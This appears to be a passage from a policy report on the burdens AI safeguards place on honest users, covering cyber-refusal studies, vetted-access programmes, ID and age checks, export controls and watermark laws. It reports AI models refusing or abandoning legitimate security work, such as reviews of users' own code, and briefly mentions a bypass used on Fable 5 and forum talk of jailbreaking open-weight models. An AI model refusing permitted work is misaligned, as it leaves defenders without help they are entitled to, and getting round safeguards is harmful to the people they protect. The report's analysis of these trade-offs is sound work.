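*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) measured how often this leads to refusals, using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams there protect live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strictest, refused 19.5%. The refusals fell mostly on urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to break into and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none about ordinary log analysis. Hugging Face's task was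 also log analysis, but its log was full of real attack commands.

These rates come from older models and aren't a guide to today's, and they count vague, generic answers as refusals. The more lasting finding is that it didn't help students to explain that they were authorised. Requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the writer was on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation, the refusal rate fell to 13.7% on the same tasks. Part of that fall may be luck, since the researchers rephrased requests that had already failed, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds anyway.

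Such explanations deserve some distrust, because anyone can type one. Suppose defenders mention their authorisation in 6% of requests and attackers, who need an excuse more often, do so in 60%. Mentioning authorisation then multiplies the odds that a request is an attack by ten. But if there is one misuse for every 10,000 honest requests, as in the earlier example, the odds rise only to one misuse for every 1,000 honest requests. Nearly everyone blocked by a filter that treated these explanations as grounds for refusal would still be an honest user.

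Better rules could help in some cases. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each request on several dimensions that affect whether the answer favours attack or defence, rather than refusing whole topics. Hugging Face's request might well have passed such a test, because an explanation of a finished attack mostly repeats what the attacker already knows but shows the victim which passwords to change. The approach helps less when somebody asks whether a newly found flaw is exploitable, since the answer is about equally useful to attackers and defenders.

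Vetted access is the usual answer when safeguards block legitimate security work. In Wybitul's version, the system sorts the model's output into categories and checks whether the user has the credentials for the relevant one. Someone can still get through with a stolen or borrowed identity, but that takes more effort than lying in a prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI both run vetted-access programmes for security work.

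### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the programme's rules at the start of December 2026. Until October, the programme had one level of access, which covered Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three, all of which include Mythos 5.2, the lightly safeguarded version of the newest Fable model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
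|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, exploit development | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |

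Defense Access is fairly easy to get. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give details such as a business registration number. Both describe their security work. An organisation must also confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the passwords programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer accept long-lived keys.

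Red Team Access requires much more. The organisation must run background checks, control the devices its testers use and restrict their outgoing network traffic. An in-house team needs proof of the company's security programme, such as an ISO 27001 or SOC 2 Type II audit or the cybersecurity section of the annual report. It must also show its own competence through certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted document from its work.

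Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access jointly with the US government. The applicant must show that it has authority to test critical systems, and must explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access.

The strictness of the upper tiers makes sense, since they unlock the most dangerous help. Vetting achieves nothing if an outsider takes over the account, so controls on devices and passwords matter as much as proof of honesty. But these controls are designed for people with employers, and an independent researcher who develops exploits for a living can't get Red Team Access as an individual, however good their record. They might get access by setting up a company and earning a CVE credit in its name, though Anthropic doesn't promise to approve everyone who meets the criteria.

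Approved users still face some burdens. Anthropic stores their data unless they have an exemption, and warns that they may still run into blocks on permitted work. In its developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit on users, and an organisation that goes over the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it fixes this. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

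### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red adds authorised attack testing and OpenAI's specialised cyber models. As at Anthropic, individuals can apply only for the lower tier.

The identity check is similar, but OpenAI asks individuals for more account security. They need a paid plan and a physical security key, and must turn off password sign-in. Anyone who loses all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account. OpenAI also gives individuals less in return. According to OpenAI's list of models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards for Blue users, who get fewer refusals only on older models such as GPT-6 Sol. An individual with Anthropic's Defense Access can use its newest model.

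OpenAI's access tiers can differ greatly in how much advanced security work they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, including ones for getting past login systems. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its public safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the separate filters but doesn't stop the model itself from refusing. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue access is therefore almost no help to researchers who need to do this advanced work. The test requests were deliberately high-risk, so the 2.0% is little guide to how useful Blue is for analysing malicious software.

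The cyber model's advantage there comes mainly from refusing fewer requests. On another of OpenAI's tests, which covers finding and reporting vulnerabilities, it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because its reports were sometimes shorter. A defender who mostly looks for flaws in code may therefore lose little by staying on Blue.

OpenAI treated rejected applicants more harshly, at least in August. According to its troubleshooting page at the time, people who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and support staff could not override or explain the result. OpenAI had also removed some individuals' Blue access to correct an error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee that they would regain access.

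Neither programme would have helped Hugging Face much unless the company had joined before the breach, and OpenAI added it only afterwards. Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is slow compared with an analysis that took hours.

### What it costs to apply

In July, Anthropic described its programme as free, so the burden on applicants comes from the time, evidence and security controls required. Neither company publishes an estimate of this burden. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to show how it varies with the size of the applicant. Everyone's time is counted at $100 an hour, and an offensive security certificate at $2,000 in fees plus 150 hours of study.

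| Applicant | What it has to do | Total cost | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank, 75 testers | 80 hours of staff time; controls and audits already in place | $8,000 | about $110 |
| Testing firm, four testers, certificates in hand | 40 hours; $1,000 for background checks and equipment | $5,000 | $1,250 |
| The same firm, needing two certificates | The above, plus 300 hours of study and $4,000 in fees | $39,000 | $9,750 |
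| Lone maintainer, Defense Access only | 3 hours; $50 for a security key | $350 | $350 |

The small firm without certificates pays about 90 times as much per tester as the bank. The exact ratio depends on the assumptions, but the small firm would pay more under almost any of them, because the bank already has most of what Anthropic asks for and can spread the paperwork over a big team. A firm with a recent CVE credit doesn't need the certificates, so the worst case applies only to firms without such proof.

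The small testing firm also waits longer than the bank. The bank tests its own systems, which every tier allows. The firm works for clients, which Anthropic treats as external use. This needs a separate approval, and the firm can request it only after joining the programme. The target times for approval are two weeks for Red Team Access and about one week for a service to customers, so the firm waits at least three weeks before it can use the model in the work it sells. In the meantime, it can use lower-tier access internally if it qualifies. A client in a hurry may hire a larger competitor that already has access, or the small firm may pass its costs on in higher fees.

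The money matters little to a lone maintainer, someone who looks after a piece of open-source software, often unpaid. The maintainer gives up some privacy and three hours in exchange for help with finding and confirming flaws. An individual cannot buy the higher tier at any price. Anthropic does offer maintainers some indirect support through a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help them secure their software. The fund, announced in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, starts with a small number of larger grants.

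Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models, and AI companies help decide who gets it. A check meant to keep criminals out can therefore also shift business towards the firms that pass it most easily.

### Developers locked out of their own code

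Many people who run into cyber safeguards don't work in security. In ./techtipsy's November blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to Anthropic's verification programme because he would have to wait several days, hand over his passport or ID card and accept data retention, and might still be rejected. He turned to open-weight models hosted in the EU, such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, fixed it and checked the result.

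This is one angry person's account, and it doesn't give the exact requests that Claude blocked. Some of the complaints are overstated. Anthropic's target for Defense Access is two days, and organisations with a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. But the main complaint is reasonable. Anthropic tells developers that they don't need the programme to review code or patch known issues, and this developer was apparently doing just that. The block may have come when he tried to prove the flaw was real, since that is closer to writing an exploit. If so, the public model could point out the problem but not help him confirm it, and he could not easily have known where the limit was.

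Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online-course company Coursera, had a similar experience in the summer. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes a security review of OpenWorker, his team's open-source agent. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol would complete the review. One stopped early and the other tried to hand over to a weaker model, so the team finished with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Ng wrote that he could see no security benefit in refusing to help a team examine its own code.

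The benefit depends on whether the model can tell whose code it is. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could have submitted the same files with the same request. Anthropic has since allowed Fable to look for vulnerabilities, starting with version 5.1. A review like Ng's would probably go further today, although the November complaint suggests that confirming what it finds can still cause trouble.

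### Moving to open-weight models

Hugging Face, the blogger and Ng's team all solved their problem by switching to a Chinese open-weight model. This is called displacement, when users move to a less protected service to avoid a check. Displacement quickly became a political argument. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also cited a single developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that American models refused to work on. Soni and Singh, reporting for Reuters, describe fears that the restrictions will drive security customers to Chinese suppliers.

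Attackers can also switch to open-weight models. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that the security company Graphistry considered GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it could recommend for near-frontier security work. In the same month, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the model to help them.

When blocked users can switch to another model, a safeguard burdens honest users less but also prevents less misuse. In the running example, a filter was worth having if the average misuse did at least 53 times as much harm as an honest request did good. Suppose every blocked defender can switch to an open-weight model and lose only a tenth of the value, while nine in ten blocked attackers switch and lose nothing. The loss to defenders and the misuse prevented both shrink to a tenth, so the threshold stays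 at 53. If defenders switch less easily and lose half the value on average, the threshold rises to 265.

The second case seems more accurate for many organisations. A criminal can download a model without permission, but a company may first have to check its contracts and its policy on Chinese software. But the large regulated firms that find switching hardest are also the most likely to pass Anthropic's and OpenAI's vetting. The most exposed organisations are those with enough rules to make switching slow and too few security staff to have applied for vetting in advance.

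Closed developers still have reasons to keep their safeguards. CEPA argues that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers, but a delay is valuable if defenders use it to find and repair flaws first. To do that, defenders need early access to the strongest models, so the benefit depends partly on quick vetting. Closed developers can also correct their mistakes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that a company can patch a jailbroken model it hosts, while nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

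Developers of open-weight models have to put safeguards in place before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. This short delay affected everyone who wanted to download the model.

A developer could create a more lasting safeguard by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data. Users wouldn't have to prove their identity or wait for approval, and removing the model's refusals wouldn't restore the missing knowledge, although further training might bring some of it back.

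But removing the data couldn't distinguish between users. If it made the model a tenth worse at hacking tasks, it would do so for both a criminal and a hospital's security team, and the hospital couldn't apply for an exemption. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, its targetedness ratio would be about 1, compared with 190 for the classifier in the running example. Removing the data makes sense only if the lost skills would have done more harm than good across everyone who uses them.

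### Honest bug reporters and Apple's cap

AI has also made it harder for honest researchers, including those who never use it, to report flaws. Apple pays outsiders who find security flaws in its products. Amateurs hoping for a reward began to send it large numbers of AI-written reports, many about flaws that didn't exist. A false report takes almost no effort to produce, but an engineer still has to check it. In June 2026 Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once, and confirmed the change to the Financial Times in August. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Caps Bug Reports After Surge in Fake AI Security Flaws* (2026) says that a researcher who reaches the limit has to wait 30 days before filing again.

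Most of these amateurs probably meant no harm, so their reports fall outside Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse. But the reports burden other people just as much as malicious ones would. A researcher who finds flaws by hand now has to limit how many reports they submit because amateurs sent in unchecked ones.

MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) describes how Bynario, a security start-up, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. One could have given an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario couldn't report it because the start-up had reached Apple's cap on submissions after sending five that year. Apple later contacted the company and is reviewing its findings.

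If the limit were five reports and each 30-day wait allowed five more, Bynario would need about nine months to submit 50. The delay would also harm Mac owners, since Apple can't fix flaws it doesn't know about. Apple says researchers "can easily request an increase to that limit at any time", which would remove most of the delay if Apple grants requests quickly. Even so, a cap based only on the number of reports most restricts the researchers who find the most real flaws. A higher starting limit for researchers with a record of valid reports would be a better-targeted response to the flood of reports, though it wouldn't help a newcomer with a serious discovery.

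Apple also tries to judge quality directly by asking researchers, in its guidelines, to provide a working exploit and avoid long AI-written descriptions. A working exploit is good evidence that a flaw is real, and requiring one discourages people who only paste in chatbot output. But Anthropic's public models won't write exploits, and its verification programme reserves exploit development for organisations. Individual bug hunters can get Defense Access, which covers checking vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's rules don't make clear whether this includes building the proof that Apple wants.

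## Access decided by documents, age and nationality

Security professionals who want looser safeguards expect to prove who they are. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also asked some ordinary Claude users for a government ID, and a person who fails this check can lose their whole account, not just one answer. The check makes it harder for banned users to return under a new email address. It also helps Anthropic enforce its age and location rules, but it doesn't show what a user intends to do with the model.

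### How Claude's identity check works

Users can't easily tell what triggers the check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* mentions access to certain capabilities, "routine platform integrity checks" and other safety and compliance measures. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) gives a narrower account from a company spokesperson, who said the checks apply to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and give those users a way to appeal. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), a check can also follow use from an unsupported country or unauthorised resale of access.

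The user needs an original, physical photo ID, such as a passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera. Persona, an outside company, collects a picture of the document and may ask for a live selfie. The data can include the ID number, the date of birth and a facial geometry template (a numerical description of the face). Persona keeps the images. Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems, but its staff can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on them.

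Anthropic doesn't accept scans, photocopies, screenshots, temporary paper IDs or digital IDs such as mobile driver's licences. It also rejects student cards, employee badges and bank cards. A physical document is harder to fake than a picture of one, but requiring it shuts out people whose only valid ID is on their phone.

A user whose check fails can try again several times, with a better photo or a different document, and then ask for help through a form. Anthropic has a separate appeal form for people it bans after verification. In April it told users that the check usually took less than five minutes, according to old versions of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). At five minutes each, a million checks would take about 83,000 hours. The check is a minor nuisance for most people but a serious burden for the minority who can't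 pass it.

The privacy terms for these checks cover Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* excludes Team and Enterprise plans and the Claude Developer Platform, which have their own commercial terms. Those customers can still face a check, because Anthropic now verifies businesses. A representative gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and shows their own photo ID. One employee can therefore do the paperwork for a whole company, while each consumer who gets a prompt has to hand over a document.

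### Valid documents that still fail

OpenAI began a similar check in April 2025 for organisations that use its API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that passing it gives access to advanced models. The person completing the check needs a physical ID from a supported country and possibly a selfie. OpenAI may also ask for business documents and compare them with official registration or tax records.

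Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which stops a banned customer from opening a string of new organisations with one passport. The limit also slows down honest people who work for several organisations. A freelance developer who used their own ID to verify five clients would verify the last one 360 days after the first. Clients can avoid this delay if someone who works there is willing to provide their own ID.

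Users of OpenAI's developer forum describe verification failures they couldn't explain. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow*, a developer working alone reports being rejected on the first attempt, although the process had seemed to succeed and the account details matched the ID. The site offered no way to retry. In another thread, *"Organization could not be verified"*, someone with a valid ID but an old photo lost the option to verify after two attempts. A third user got through after OpenAI reset the check. These complaints show how much rejected users depend on a person being able to step in, though they can't establish how often the system rejects valid documents.

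Some people have no document to retry with. The World Bank estimated from 2021 data that about 850 million people lacked official ID, most of them in poorer countries in Africa and South Asia. Many of them are children and many others have no internet access, so the figure doesn't measure how many people AI companies turn away. But a farmer without ID who starts using Claude on a cheap phone has no other way to pass its identity check. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions to its own process.

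Other people have an ID that isn't currently acceptable. Anthropic requires it to be legible, undamaged and in date. Someone who loses a driver's licence may get a temporary paper one while the new card is in the post, but paper IDs aren't accepted for Claude's check. Without a passport, they may have to wait several weeks, which is annoying but much less serious than permanent exclusion.

### Adults judged to be children

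Age checks use weaker evidence than identity checks, at least at first. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as conversation topics, times of use and account age. Its estimate can override the date of birth the user gave at registration. Such a system would presumably classify a student who asks about homework at four in the afternoon as under 18, but it might also do the same to a teacher preparing lessons.

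If the system flags an adult as possibly under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The adult can still use the account, but with limits on graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play and some features. They can confirm their age through Persona with a selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country. But OpenAI warns that verification isn't available for every account, and that its mobile apps have been showing the option to some people who can't use it.

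Claude has no version for teenagers, because Anthropic requires every user to be at least 18. When Anthropic finds signs that a child is using an account, it pauses the account until the user proves their age. An adult mistaken for a child is therefore harmed much more on Claude, where they lose the entire service and all their saved chats, than on ChatGPT, where they lose some kinds of conversation. OpenAI reduced the harm of each error without making its guesses more accurate, but to do this it had to build a product for children, which Anthropic has chosen not to do.

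New laws in some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the result to developers. Claude's app blocks anyone the store lists as under 18. Anthropic can't correct the store's records, so an adult wrongly listed as under 18 has to ask Apple or Google to fix the mistake.

The checks can also fail people with disabilities. In *Help with age verification*, a thread on a forum for blind and low-vision Apple users, Seamus (2026) says Anthropic paused his Claude account in May because it thought he was a child. The face scan never produced an estimate of his age, and he had no ID yet. The link for proving his age would expire after 28 days.

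Seamus got back in only in November, after obtaining a state ID. By then he was using an app from Yoti, the company behind the age check. Positioning his face for the camera was still inaccessible, so he used an alternative test in which his phone's screen reader read out three words for him to repeat, but that didn't settle his age either. He struggled to frame the ID in the camera, and then needed a second device to scan a code, which he could do only because he has some sight. He doesn't give his age and mentions being at school, so Anthropic may have been right in May, but a blind adult of 40 would have had to get through the same steps.

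### How wrong a face scan can be

Estimating age from a face spares people from showing an ID, and nearly everyone with a phone can try it. Yoti's *Facial Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) describes the company's technology as "accurate across gender and skin tone". But *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls such estimates inaccurate near the age threshold.

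The US standards institute NIST published the best-known independent tests in 2024. It ran six companies' algorithms, including Yoti's, on about 11.5 million photos from US government databases, such as visa photos, border photos and police mugshots. On a set of about six million visa photos, the most accurate algorithm misjudged age by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best one in NIST's 2014 tests. Errors were almost always larger for women than for men, and NIST could not explain why. Accuracy also varied with age, image quality and region of birth, and no algorithm was the best for every group.

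An average error of three years matters a great deal to a person of 19. The table shows a simplified calculation that assumes the errors follow a bell curve, average 3.1 years in size and are equally likely to be too high or too low. The first column of results is for a system that accepts anyone who looks at least 18. The second is for one that adds a safety margin by asking for ID from anyone who looks younger than 25.

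| True age | Accepted if they look 18 or over | Accepted if they look 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 19 | 60% | 6% |
| 25 | 96% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

The margin cuts the share of 17-year-olds who get through from 40% to 2%, but it requires nearly every 19-year-old and half of 25-year-olds to show ID. Real systems may do better near 18, since the 3.1 years is an average over people of many ages, but the pattern would be similar. Young adults bear most of the burden of keeping children out, and they are also less likely than older adults to have several forms of ID.

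A difference in average error between groups can produce a larger difference in wrongful rejections at the age threshold. Suppose the average error is four years for women and 3.1 for men. With no safety margin, the system would reject about 8% of 25-year-old women and 4% of 25-year-old men, so an average error less than a third larger would double the rate of false positives.

KGI concludes that no single kind of evidence is good enough and that a service should accept several. It also recommends letting users choose a more private method first if they have one, rather than making everyone follow a fixed order. This would help someone who has a passport but whose age the software misjudges from their face, and someone without a passport whose age it judges correctly. A young-looking adult with no ID would still have no way to pass the check.

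### Stolen IDs and more private proofs

People who pass a check still take on a risk, because somebody now holds a copy of their documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that an intruder had broken into a contractor's customer support system. The breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The contractor used the photos to review appeals about age, so the people affected probably included adults who had to prove their age because Discord's system had wrongly taken them for children.

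Users can change a stolen password in a minute, but a stolen photo of a passport can help a fraudster impersonate its owner until the passport expires, and people can't change their face if a scan of it is stolen. A company that suffers such a theft may pay for investigators, lawyers and new software. Its users have to watch for fraud for years, and few could prove which theft caused it.

Deleting images sooner reduces this risk. Persona deletes the IDs and selfies it collects for ChatGPT's age checks within seven days. Anthropic also uses Persona, but its help page doesn't specify how long Persona keeps Claude users' images. If a service checks 1,000 people a day, a thief who breaks in once could take 7,000 people's documents under a seven-day rule and 365,000 under a one-year rule. But the Discord theft involved appeals, which often take longer than routine checks and pass through more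 people's hands. A short deletion period for routine checks wouldn't protect people who appeal if support staff kept their own copies.

Digital credentials let people prove a fact about themselves without handing over a document. A government or another trusted body checks a person's ID once and puts a signed credential on their phone. When a website asks for proof of age, the phone uses cryptography to show that it holds a valid credential for someone over 18, without revealing the name, birth date or ID number. In a well-designed system, two websites can't combine their records to discover that they share a visitor, and the issuer doesn't learn which sites the person uses. The website also has no passport photos that a hacker could steal.

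Proof of age alone is less useful against repeated misuse, because a banned user could present it again from a new account. The credential can solve this by giving each person a fixed pseudonym for each website, so that the site recognises a returning user without knowing who they are. But it can't stop someone from lending their phone to a child or selling access to a criminal. It also doesn't help people who lack the ID or smartphone needed to get a credential, and KGI notes that many of the most private designs aren't widely available. Mobile driver's licences would be a natural starting point for such credentials, but Claude's identity check doesn't accept them.

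Seamus can reuse his Yoti account as proof without another face scan, but only with services that accept Yoti. He expects more trouble with any that use another company.

### Avoiding the check

Some people respond to an age check by going elsewhere. The best evidence comes from pornography sites, not from AI. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) studied US states that had passed laws requiring these sites to verify visitors' ages.

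They compared Google searches in each of these states with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without such a law, built to match the state's searches before its law passed. The gap between the two after the law passed is an estimate of its effect. The researchers registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis with many combinations of data and method, so that the result wouldn't depend on one convenient choice.

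Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches had risen by 48% for the largest site that didn't comply and by 24% for VPNs, which can hide a user's location. The study measures searches rather than visits, and it can't separate children from adults. The complying site had also blocked users in most of these states instead of checking their ages, which explains part of the fall. Still, many people clearly looked for a way around the rules, including through a site that ignored them.

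AI companies should expect some displacement too, but perhaps less than pornography sites, which are close substitutes for one another. A person who leaves Claude or ChatGPT may lose years of saved conversations and end up with a weaker model. Those who most want to avoid showing an ID include criminals and people with good reasons for privacy, such as dissidents and abuse victims. If a check drives away both groups, its operator sees fewer suspicious accounts and may think the check is working better than it is.

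### Bans after a Russian or Chinese passport

A passport also shows nationality. In October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who had lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic officially offers Claude. Anthropic had charged him for another subscription period two days before the ban. Users in Georgia and Armenia with Russian documents described similar problems.

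Anthropic's published rules restrict access by location, not citizenship, and Russia is not on its list of supported countries. The rules also exclude companies abroad that are controlled from unsupported places. These rules should not bar a Russian in New Zealand. A user in Georgia received a letter saying that automated systems had found many "signals" of policy violations and that staff had confirmed them, but the letter didn't say what he had done.

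Nationality may not be the cause of the bans. Russian passport holders are more likely than others to have used Claude from Russia through a VPN, which breaks the location rule. Those who passed the check also had little reason to post about it. Results for Chinese passports have varied. EconoTimes describes a user who passed on 31 October and lost the account after a second review on 12 November, while others continued to use Claude. Anthropic had published no totals by then and had not commented on the Russian complaints, so outsiders couldn't tell how many people it had banned or why.

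Anthropic could easily reduce this uncertainty by telling people which rule it believes they broke. Until at least June, its help page listed creating an account from an unsupported location and use by under-18s among the reasons for a ban after verification. The current page mentions only violations of its usage policy or terms. A vague explanation may make it harder for misusers to learn how Anthropic detects them, but an honest user who doesn't know the reason for a ban won't know to send the lease or visa that would show it was a mistake.

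### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models, including Americans'. Its other models stayed available.

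In its letter, the government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic learned that officials were worried about the Amazon researchers' method of getting Fable 5 to find software flaws. It replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, and that no company could release a new model if every narrow bypass led to a recall. Anthropic also says it supports a power to block unsafe models, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process. The company had an obvious interest in getting its product back, but the government has published little that would let anyone test its case.

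There is a reasonable security case for considering nationality. Foreign intelligence services are among the most capable attackers, and American courts can more easily punish Americans than foreigners for misusing a model. US export rules already treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. Officials who learn of a possible weakness in a powerful new model may also want to restrict the model before investigating, especially if they think a delay could be disastrous.

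But nationality is a very poor guide to intent. The bypass would have worked equally well for an American or a foreign criminal, and a foreign spy is better placed than most people to pose as an American. Suppose foreigners account for half of all legitimate use of Fable 5. Even if they were responsible for every misuse, a perfect nationality filter would flag 100% of misuse and 50% of legitimate use, which is a targetedness ratio of 2 by Anderljung and Hazell's formula. The classifier in the running example has a ratio of 190. Since Anthropic had to shut out everyone, the ratio in practice was 1.

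At a ratio of 2, the average misuse in that example would have to do 5,000 times as much harm as an honest request does good, rather than 53 times. A ban on foreigners could still pass this test, but only if the model were dangerous enough and the people it stopped had no good alternative. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could already do the same, so the suspension probably prevented very little harm, though officials may not have known this when they acted.

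The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations that Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations in Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders waited longer for Mythos while the company negotiated their access with the government.

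When access returned, Anthropic said it would give government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also installed the stricter classifier, so the settlement replaced a short, total loss of access with a smaller, longer-lasting burden on programmers of every nationality.

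The order may also have created work for companies that only use AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of users. An engineering firm with staff from 20 countries might have to record everyone's citizenship and be ready to withdraw a tool from some of them at short notice. Its foreign employees would then be less useful to the firm.

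Anthropic introduced Claude's ID checks two months before the order, though some users suspected they were a response to it. Gizmodo judged in *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* that the checks probably wouldn't help bring the model back. The checks reach only some users, and a driver's licence usually doesn't show citizenship. If Anthropic had known everyone's nationality, Americans could have kept both models in June. Nationality records would also make the next order easier to issue, because the people it cut off would mostly be foreigners, who can't vote in US elections.

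## Watermarks, AI labels and AI-text detectors

Watermarks and labels are meant to help people tell AI-made text and pictures from human ones after the output leaves the service. A watermark is a hidden pattern that software can find, while a label is a notice that readers can see. Some schools and employers also use AI-text detectors, which estimate from style alone whether a machine wrote a text. Watermarks and labels mostly burden people who use AI honestly, but detectors also burden people who don't use it at all, because they can flag an essay that a student wrote without AI.

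### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, who develop AI systems or offer them under their own name, to put a machine-readable mark in the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. Deployers, who use those systems, must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. They don't have to label text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission also makes an exception for standard editing, such as correcting spelling and grammar.

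According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, both duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market, so the marking duty now covers those systems too.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to compliance. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that providers who sign it must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. They must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally for free. By 2 February 2027, they must make their detectors work together so that a newspaper, for example, doesn't have to try each company's tool. Companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and the European Commission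 says different national authorities will assess these case by case.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that when the Act took effect on 2 August, it applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. The state removed that threshold on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the law now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. Developers must embed hidden data about the system and the time of creation, and provide a free tool for reading it. They no longer have to offer users a visible label. From January 2027, large platforms must check for the hidden data and show people what they find.

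China has required both visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 2025. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content also require online platforms to check what people upload. If a file has no hidden mark but the platform finds other traces of AI, the platform must label it as suspected AI content. A photographer whose real picture looks artificial to the platform's software can receive this label without having used AI.

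| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marking by older systems | 2 August 2026; no size threshold since 30 September | 1 September 2025 |
| Hidden mark | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Metadata in generated files |
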